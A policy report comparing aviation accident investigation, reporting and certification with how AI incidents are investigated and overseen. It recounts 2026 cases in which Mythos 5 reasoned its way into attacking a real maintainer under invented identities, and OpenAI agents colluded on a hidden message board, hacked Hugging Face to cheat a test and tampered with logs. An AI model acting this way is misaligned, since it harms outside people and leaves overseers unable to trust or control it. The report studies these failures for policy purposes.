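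Anthropic then searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning. Mild versions appeared in roughly 2 to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes, but the rate did not rise as training went on, so training did not seem to reward it. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

Anthropic found a likely contributor to the biased reasoning in Mythos 5. During development, it trained one version of the model with some early exercises that rewarded accepting that a task was blocked, and another version without them. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it a wider set of such exercises. The copy averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning,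 compared with 4.1 for the released model. This supports Anthropic's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the experiment did more than restore the missing exercises.

The lack of a single root cause is familiar to air accident investigators, but the NTSB could explain how each factor contributed to the Washington collision. Anthropic can say that certain training exercises probably matter, but it cannot explain how training produced a model whose reasoning led it to disregard the evidence.

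### The October follow-ups

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis of AISI's incident. They had shared their findings while working on them.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports AISI's experiments. During long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with all 16, it went ahead with the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

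This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's finding that one blunt statement was enough to stop the upload. The tasks differed, and the position of the information may also matter. Anthropic's statement was in the latest result the model saw, while AISI's additions were in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic's experiment with reminders suggests that recent information has far more effect than earlier information.

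Six of the seven models in AISI's replays often attacked even though they answered that attacking would harm real people. AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider most often, in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, though it usually stated that the results it saw were fabricated. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four models in 1% or less.

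Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", much the same diagnosis as Anthropic's. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models gave about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random errors would also have favoured the opposite conclusion.

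Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, writes that the model's conduct involved severe overreach and dishonesty. Anthropic judged its own four incidents less harshly and found no attempt to conceal anything.

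XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better. The models could have improved because of better training, or they could be recognising tests more often. AISI says it cannot confidently credit the training. Its caution seems justified, since Anthropic's evidence for the benefits of training also comes from simulated tests.

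### Hugging Face and the outside investigators

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages. The store gradually became a message board, although most of the agents were supposed to be working separately. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a security problem with the store on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board.

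Over the next few days, they used it to coordinate the break-in at Hugging Face, mainly to cheat on their test. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. As at Washington, some people had seen warning signs, but nobody with the authority to act had connected them.

OpenAI named four patterns that contributed: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already got the correct answer by cheating, but many carried on because they had read online about a stricter check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not use.

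OpenAI asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. This excluded most of the early warning signs, as well as the agents' later break-in to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters.

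METR and Redwood published 91 pages on 26 August, alongside OpenAI's own 37-page report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. The agents found within four hours a way to cheat on the whole test, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and some tried to tamper with logs.

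noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes a statement from the investigators' report that they took no payment from OpenAI for the work. They also wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI could redact the text and refuse access in future, and that no other industry would call such a report independent. The objection does not show that any finding is wrong, but it describes the arrangement fairly. OpenAI chose its investigator, whereas the NTSB investigates by law and chooses which companies may take part.

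Anthropic offered METR broader terms. Their agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. AISI is part of the government, but it was investigating its own tests. It has also been sharing transcripts with METR for an independent review. METR does not appear to have published its findings on either set of incidents by early December 2026.

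METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR would prefer that independent researchers do that work or at least review it.

There is also no equivalent of the NTSB to follow up on recommendations. AISI and the two companies each drew up their own list of fixes and report on their own progress. AISI, for example, committed to tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that every task has a legitimate solution, and published an update on its security changes in October.

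### What records an investigation needs

Aviation settled the question of records by requiring recorders in the aircraft. The 2026 incidents give a good idea of what AI investigators need.

Investigators need the full transcript, including the model's unabridged reasoning and any summaries it wrote for itself. Järviniemi and colleagues had access to the full reasoning and doubt they could have understood the incident without it.

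Resampling works only if the exact version of the model involved in the incident can still run. Companies replace models quickly, and some of the models investigated were prototypes or early versions that nobody planned to release, so companies have to decide deliberately to keep them.

To reconstruct the agents' surroundings, investigators need the prompt, the network settings and traffic logs, and anything the agents left in other systems. OpenAI's staff lost evidence when they erased the first message board, much as Alaska Airlines did when its voice recording was overwritten. OpenAI could still date the first note to 12 May.

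AISI suspected that training had contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour but lacked the information to test the idea. Anthropic could compare versions of the model because it had kept them.

These records also have to be kept for a long time. Anthropic could investigate a January incident in August only because the transcript still existed. AISI has searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agents must not be able to alter the records, as some have tried to do.

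Publishing records of AI incidents raises different issues from those in aviation, where US law keeps cockpit audio private. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, with light redactions, so that others could check its analysis. It withheld the remaining transcripts to protect the organisations that its models had attacked.

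## Who must report failures, and to whom

Investigators can study only the failures they hear about. News of a crash spreads at once, but a misheard instruction that hurts nobody usually stays unknown unless someone involved reports it.

### The reports NASA collects

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines (NASA, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*, 2026).

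The FAA started its own reporting programme in May 1975, with little success. It realised that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from AOPA, the US private pilots' association. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to act as a neutral third party. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

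Anyone in aviation can file a report, and the FAA offers an incentive to do so. It may still record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they meet the conditions in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
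- The person can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

The reporter's name and address go on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's analysts, who include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, may phone the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date and return it to the reporter, who needs it as proof to claim immunity. NASA destroys the original report and keeps a record with no name on it.

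Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If a report describes a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it but can't order them to act. After one alert in 2023, the airport in Los Angeles agreed to enlarge a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather and move it closer to the runway edge.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023. In February 2026, it received 8,846. More than half of those came from airline and air taxi pilots and 1,302 from flight attendants, but only 266 from controllers and 260 from mechanics. These figures are a poor measure of how dangerous flying is, because they depend on how much people fly and how willing they are to report. The total fell to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

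Immunity is not the only motive for reporting. AOPA reported in 2018 that about 42% of reports had nothing to do with broken rules.

Aviation reporting is based on just culture, the principle that people can report honest mistakes without punishment but can still be punished for recklessness. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives the example of an airline crew who landed on a taxiway in 2017 and reported it themselves. They explained that the taxiway lights were the only ones they could see. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the outage could have misled the next crew too.

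### Flight data and the airlines' safety team

Crews can't report what they don't notice, so airlines also analyse the data that their aircraft record on every flight. The FAA combines this flight data with written reports in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). By 2018, the operators supplying data accounted for 99% of US commercial airline operations.

The combination can reveal problems with safety equipment. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Voluntary reports showed that some pilots had begun to discount its warnings because so many seemed wrong. Analysts found what was triggering the false alarms, the industry made two changes, and reports of false alarms fell.

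Those changes came from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which government and industry set up in 1997. In the 30 months to January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. In response, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years.

The team includes manufacturers, airlines, unions, the FAA and NASA, with one co-chair from government and one from industry. Membership is voluntary, but the representatives are senior enough to commit their organisations, and all are expected to support a decision once it is made. Members may not pass on sensitive data without its owner's permission. Higgins describes the team's rule that airlines do not compete on safety, which makes it easier to share such data.

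An article in AeroSafety World (2007), written by an FAA analyst who took part, describes how the team worked. The team's first group studied ten crashes in which crews had flown into the ground while still in control of the aircraft. For each crash, the group reconstructed the sequence of events, listed what had gone wrong and proposed remedies. It then scored the 106 proposed remedies for likely effectiveness. A second group eliminated those that were too expensive, too slow or technically impractical. By October 2007, the team had completed 40 of its 65 projects across all types of accident.

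The team estimated that its projects had reduced risk by 73%, just short of the goal. To get this figure, its analysts weighted past accidents by severity and judged how much each project would have reduced the risk of each one. The FAA says the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits new aircraft and regulations as well as the team.

Neither figure isolates the team's contribution. The team began work after an unusually bad run of accidents, so some improvement was likely anyway. It chose its projects by studying the accidents that killed the most people, so it probably deserves a good share of the credit, but 73% is best read as an informed estimate.

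### Warnings that nobody acted on

The United States had all of these systems when the collision near Washington happened in January 2025. Airline pilots had been filing about 18 reports a year of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. Radar data, which the FAA had not used to find close calls, showed many more. On the two helicopter routes nearest the airport, helicopters came within 500 feet of arriving or departing aeroplanes between five and six times a month.

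Homendy gives several reasons why these warnings did not lead to action. An FAA system automatically flagged 874 risky encounters in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but the staff who reviewed them classified none as a near midair collision. They were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule.

The information was also scattered. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, and the airline had no access to the radar measurements. Helicopter crews often never learned that they had set off a collision alarm in an airliner. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

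The tower's controllers understood the danger best. After a near miss in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing the stretch of helicopter route where the two aircraft later collided. The FAA did not adopt the proposal, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger areas, or "hotspots", on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used "hotspot" only for hazards on the ground.

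The NTSB concluded that managers in the FAA's air traffic organisation had failed to foster a just culture. Controllers at the tower said they felt comfortable filing confidential reports, and people had filed 520 about the airport in less than 13 years. But some staff elsewhere in the organisation feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final.

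An AI reporting system could fail the same way. It needs people who look for patterns across companies and can get an answer when they raise a concern.

### What AI developers must report

The new AI laws require companies to report their own failures. Aviation also has compulsory reporting, but its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) relies on individuals to report voluntarily.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces its text. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act borrows some key definitions from California's law but sets a much shorter reporting deadline. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, summarises the kinds of incident the act covers. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models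 since August 2025, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

| | California | New York | European Union (most capable models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Much the same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights |
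| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same reason | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
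| Who else learns of it | Possibly lawmakers, the governor and other agencies; an anonymised yearly summary | The office will publish yearly reports from 2028 | Other authorities, under confidentiality rules |
| Near misses | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | Generally not |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

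Most of the incidents that came to light in summer 2026 probably fell outside California's definition, since nobody died or was injured. The definition does cover a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Mythos 5's conduct doesn't qualify because it invented identities to fool an outside programmer, not its developer. The OpenAI agents that tried to tamper with logs come closer to qualifying, but they probably didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely.

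The European position is less clear because of a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code, companies have five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, and between two and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to be the sort of event the code was meant for. The code covers near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident.

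The EU has separate rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices. Providers of these "high-risk" systems must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where the incident happened, normally within 15 days. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

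The public will learn little from California's reports. CalMatters (2025) reports that nobody can obtain them through records requests, and that even the copies sent to lawmakers may have trade secrets removed. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Other companies could learn from it only if it described how each incident happened. New York's reports may not contain much more, since Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists only a "short and plain statement" of the incident among the required contents.

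One California provision could reveal problems earlier by requiring large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. Those summaries are confidential too.

### Proposals for an AI investigator

Several groups want a system that covers more than these laws do. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts events that nearly cause harm as incidents. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary hub, inspired partly by the ASRS, that would take reports of dangerous capabilities as well as actual harm. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a similar idea for voluntary reports of near misses.

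CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent agency that would investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents and publish safety recommendations, much as the NTSB does. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) goes further and proposes that a government agency take part in rewriting companies' safety procedures after an incident. That would avoid the long delays that follow many NTSB recommendations, but companies might be less candid with an agency that could change how they work, a problem the FAA also had in 1975.

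A state could start on a smaller scale. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a plan that Michelle Sipics wrote for Utah at the Aspen Policy Academy. Utah's AI office exempts some companies from certain rules while they test new products under supervision. Under the plan, when one of these products caused harm, officials, developers and outside experts would investigate together, and companies would pledge to publish the findings. The state has some leverage because the companies want the exemptions. But the plan covers only direct harm, which excludes near misses. Its reach is also limited because most frontier models are developed outside Utah.

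*From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2021) focuses more on how investigators should think. The title contrasts the police in the film *Blade Runner*, who hunt down and destroy rogue androids, with "tin kickers", a nickname for people who pick through aircraft wreckage. Macrae, a safety researcher at the University of Nottingham, thinks people already respond to AI failures much like the film's police, by singling out a faulty machine or a human operator, asking which rule was broken and assigning blame, often in secret. Air crash investigators instead ask why an action made sense to the people involved, and they include everyone affected in the inquiry while keeping control of the findings.

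This approach suits the 2026 incidents well. Withdrawing Mythos 5 would not have revealed that Anthropic had left a connection open or that AISI needed live monitoring. Macrae also acknowledges the obstacles. The NTSB has already investigated crashes involving automated cars, but Tesla did not acknowledge the NTSB's recommendations after a fatal crash in 2016.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The closest American precedent for an AI investigator is the short-lived Cyber Safety Review Board, which was modeled on the NTSB. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022. It brought officials and private experts together to review major computer security failures.

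The board's best-known report, published in 2024, examined how hackers linked to China had broken into the email accounts of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems. Although the board lacked the NTSB's legal powers, it found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and it criticised the company's security culture.

But the board had no power to demand documents, and its private-sector members kept their jobs, some at companies that competed with those under review. It also depended on the government's goodwill. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this one. The board had not finished investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies.

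Unlike the NTSB, which Congress created by law, an AI board that existed only by executive order could disappear as quickly as the cyber board did, perhaps during an inquiry that the government or a large company disliked.

### Just culture under AI conditions

Even a permanent board would depend on people being willing to talk, and AI companies have reasons to keep quiet. One is the risk of being sued, which can make a company hesitate to write down what went wrong. According to Tech Policy Press, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. OpenAI, which defends its protections for young users, also faces more than a dozen private suits.

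The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis argues for separating incident reporting from liability. SB 53 does so only in part. It exempts incident reports from public-records requests but does not bar their use in court, unlike the law on the NTSB's final reports.

The FAA's protection for people who report through the ASRS covers only the FAA's own penalties, and it excludes accidents. Bereaved families can still sue an airline using evidence from other sources. A similar rule for AI could encourage companies to report near misses without protecting them from lawsuits over deaths.

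Employees also need to know what they can safely say. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

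The public evidence does not show who is right. Just culture does not protect every disclosure, and CAST also has strict rules about confidential data. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, colleagues who can't tell what the three did wrong may decide to say less to outsiders. Aviation reduces this uncertainty by publishing the conditions for immunity in advance and giving people somewhere to report outside their employer.

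SB 53 bars retaliation against certain safety staff who report what they reasonably believe is a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The protection against retaliation covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so it does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law does not protect evaluators from retaliation.

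Competition law may be another obstacle. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

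Airlines in CAST share data and adopt common safety measures with the regulator present, but they do not agree to fly less or to delay new aircraft. AI companies could probably defend a similar exchange of incident reports more easily than a joint slowdown, which would restrict what they offer customers. The lawsuit could still make their lawyers wary of both. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but said they would welcome guidance from regulators.

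## Mandated inspection and certification

Certification takes place before an aircraft carries passengers, while investigators and reporting systems deal with things that have already gone wrong. Nobody may legally fly a civil aircraft in the United States without an airworthiness certificate, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering.

### Approving the design, the factory and the aircraft

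The manufacturer begins by describing the new aircraft to the FAA and applying for a type certificate. The FAA decides which rules the design must meet, and writes special conditions for any novel feature that existing rules do not cover. The manufacturer proposes how it will show compliance with each rule, by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes seven phases in all, ending with approval of the factory.

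The manufacturer tests the aircraft before the FAA does. The federal rules in eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* generally prohibit the manufacturer from changing the aircraft between the two sets of tests, so the FAA tests the same machine that the manufacturer checked.

To get the certificate, the manufacturer submits drawings, test reports and calculations, and states in writing that it has met every requirement. The FAA must find that the design meets the rules, or makes up for any shortfall in some other way. It must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe, so it can refuse a design even if it meets every written rule. Certifying a completely new type takes five to nine years, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*.

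A type certificate covers only the design. To build the aircraft in quantity, the manufacturer also needs a production certificate, which requires a written system for checking suppliers, inspecting work, setting aside faulty parts and tracing defects in products that have already left the factory. The FAA audits this system before issuing the certificate and can inspect the factory and its suppliers afterwards.

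Finally, each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in condition to fly safely. Under the eCFR text, a manufacturer with a production certificate can get one "without further showing", although the FAA may inspect the aircraft first. In practice, this step relies heavily on the manufacturer's own inspections.

### Maintenance, directives and grounding

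An airworthiness certificate stays valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules. Industry groups draw up a list of the minimum maintenance tasks for each aircraft type, the FAA approves it, and airlines base their own programmes on it. The FAA's *Maintenance Review Board Report Maintenance Type Board, and OEM/TCH Inspection Program Procedures* (2010) gives guidelines for this work.

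As SKYbrary's *Maintenance Programme* explains, mechanics repeat tasks after a set number of flight hours, flights or months. Parts age in different ways. Each flight stretches a pressurised fuselage, for example, while corrosion continues even when the aircraft is parked.

The larger maintenance checks are named by letter. According to Boeing's *how to approach aircraft heavy maintenance*, a C check comes every 18 to 24 months and takes a week or two. A D check comes every six to 12 years and can keep the aircraft out of service for months while mechanics open it up and inspect the structure for problems such as corrosion and metal fatigue. An authorised person must sign for the work before the aircraft returns to service, and the captain can still refuse to fly it.

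If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that probably affects other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, which can require inspections, repairs or limits on how airlines use the aircraft. Unlike the NTSB's recommendations, directives are legally binding. Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, every flight by a noncompliant aircraft is a separate violation. In an emergency, the FAA can ground an entire type immediately.

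### Certifying software

The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) explains that software normally keeps doing exactly what its programmers told it to do. It does not corrode or crack, but it can be dangerous if its specification was wrong or incomplete, or if someone uses it in circumstances the programmers did not plan for. Periodic inspection would reveal little about either problem, so regulators look closely at how a company developed the software.

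The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the industry published in 2011 and the FAA accepts as a way of showing compliance. It has five levels of assurance, based on how much harm a failure could do. Level A, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, has 71 objectives. Level D has 26, and Level E, for software with no effect on safety, has none.

Developers must be able to trace every requirement in both directions. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how this works for Level A software. Engineers break each requirement for the aircraft system into broad software requirements, then into detailed ones, and finally into code and tests. Reviewers must also be able to trace any piece of code back to the requirement it serves. If there is none, they record a fault even if the code works, because nobody has justified its presence in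 the aircraft.

Level A also has demanding rules on testing. Suppose some code should push the nose down only if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the nose is too high. Testers must show that each of these three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes at least four tests.

These methods are good at finding differences between the code and its requirements, but they cannot show that the requirements are right. The Boeing 737 MAX had a function with much the same logic as this example, and on both flights that crashed, it did what its designers had specified.

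### The 737 MAX

Boeing applied to certify the MAX in January 2012, and the FAA approved it in March 2017. The FAA treated the MAX as a modified version of the previous 737, with "minor changes", and amended the existing type certificate. A manufacturer needs a new certificate only if the changes are so extensive that the FAA must investigate almost the whole design again. Otherwise, the manufacturer can often follow older rules for the parts that have not changed.

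The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher, which made the nose more likely to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS automatically moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. The aircraft had two sensors to measure that angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

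Engineers rate each possible failure by its likely effects, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it with the usual controls. In simulator tests of this assumption, pilots faced the unexpected movement of the tail but not the sensor failure that might cause it. The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that a real sensor failure would also set off a stall warning and misleading alerts about speed and altitude.

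During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. The FAA staff responsible for pilot training did not know about these changes, and the airlines' manuals left out MCAS. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those staff. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022.

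On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still allowed the MAX to fly while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people, for a total of 346 deaths in the two crashes.

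Regulators in dozens of countries grounded the MAX while the FAA was still defending its safety, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). The FAA grounded it on 13 March with its *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019), and the US grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited its power so that pilots could always overcome it. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2022) explains that airlines had to retrain their pilots and make the required corrections before flying the aircraft again.

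### Who did the certifying

Much of the criticism after the crashes concerned delegation, in which the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees do part of the certification work. The FAA says delegation dates from the 1920s and that Congress has pushed it to delegate more. It also insists that it has "never allowed companies to police themselves".

This describes the law accurately, since the employees act for the FAA, which remains responsible. But they also work for the company whose product they are judging. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing had come to certify 96% of the MAX's parts itself. It also reports that, in internal surveys, 39% of Boeing's authorised employees perceived "undue pressure" from managers and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

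Delegation was not the only problem with the MAX's certification. FAA pilots and engineers tested MCAS in flight, but its rating still rested on a mistaken assumption about how pilots would react. Classifying the MAX as a modification also limited how much of the aircraft the FAA re-examined. Downer argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that regulators can demand more scrutiny of new designs than of "light modifications" but can never define the difference perfectly.

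Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gives more protection to their employees who report problems. The FAA must approve each employee who does delegated work, and companies face penalties for interfering with these employees. The FAA must also check the underlying assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates findings about critical systems. This last change most directly addresses what went wrong in the rating of MCAS.

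### The missing bolts

The panel that blew out of the Alaska Airlines 737-9 in January 2024 had a reasonable design, but its bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it so a contractor could repair damaged rivets nearby. NTSB investigators found that nobody had recorded opening the panel. A record would have prompted an inspection when workers closed the panel.

Downer thinks this was more worrying than a subtle engineering failure. He expects airliners to fail occasionally because of something their designers could not reasonably have foreseen, but securing bolts is one of the easiest parts of making a reliable aircraft. Writing soon after the accident, before the NTSB had confirmed the cause, he saw it as a sign that Boeing's culture had declined. One accident is weak evidence for that, though Downer also points to the MAX crashes and to trouble with Boeing's Starliner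 spacecraft.

The FAA had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft after the crashes and was still doing so when Boeing delivered this one in October 2023, but this stricter arrangement did not catch the mistake. The bolts belonged behind a cabin wall panel, where an inspector doing a final check would not see them, and the aircraft was too new to have had a major maintenance check. The best chance to find the problem was in the factory, when workers closed the panel.

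The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and ordered inspections, which reportedly found badly fastened panels on others. It also capped Boeing's 737 production and did not relax the cap until October 2025. The FAA could impose the cap without finding a design flaw, because a manufacturer's permission to build aircraft depends on the quality of its work.

### Auditing AI companies

No regulator has to approve a frontier model in this way before its release. Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits by outside experts, who would use confidential information to check an AI company's safety and security claims. They want auditors to assess the whole company, because it may control its public chatbot well but not a more powerful model that it uses only internally. The 2026 incidents support this approach, since some involved models that nobody planned to release.

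Their paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An auditor working at a higher level takes less on trust and can rule out more kinds of mistake or deception.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors might still miss | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; testing several versions of a model from outside, plus a few internal documents | Anything the company hides, and abilities that take skill to bring out | Already |
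| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's workings, samples of training logs, safety records and staff interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, training data, staff and decisions | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring equipment | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

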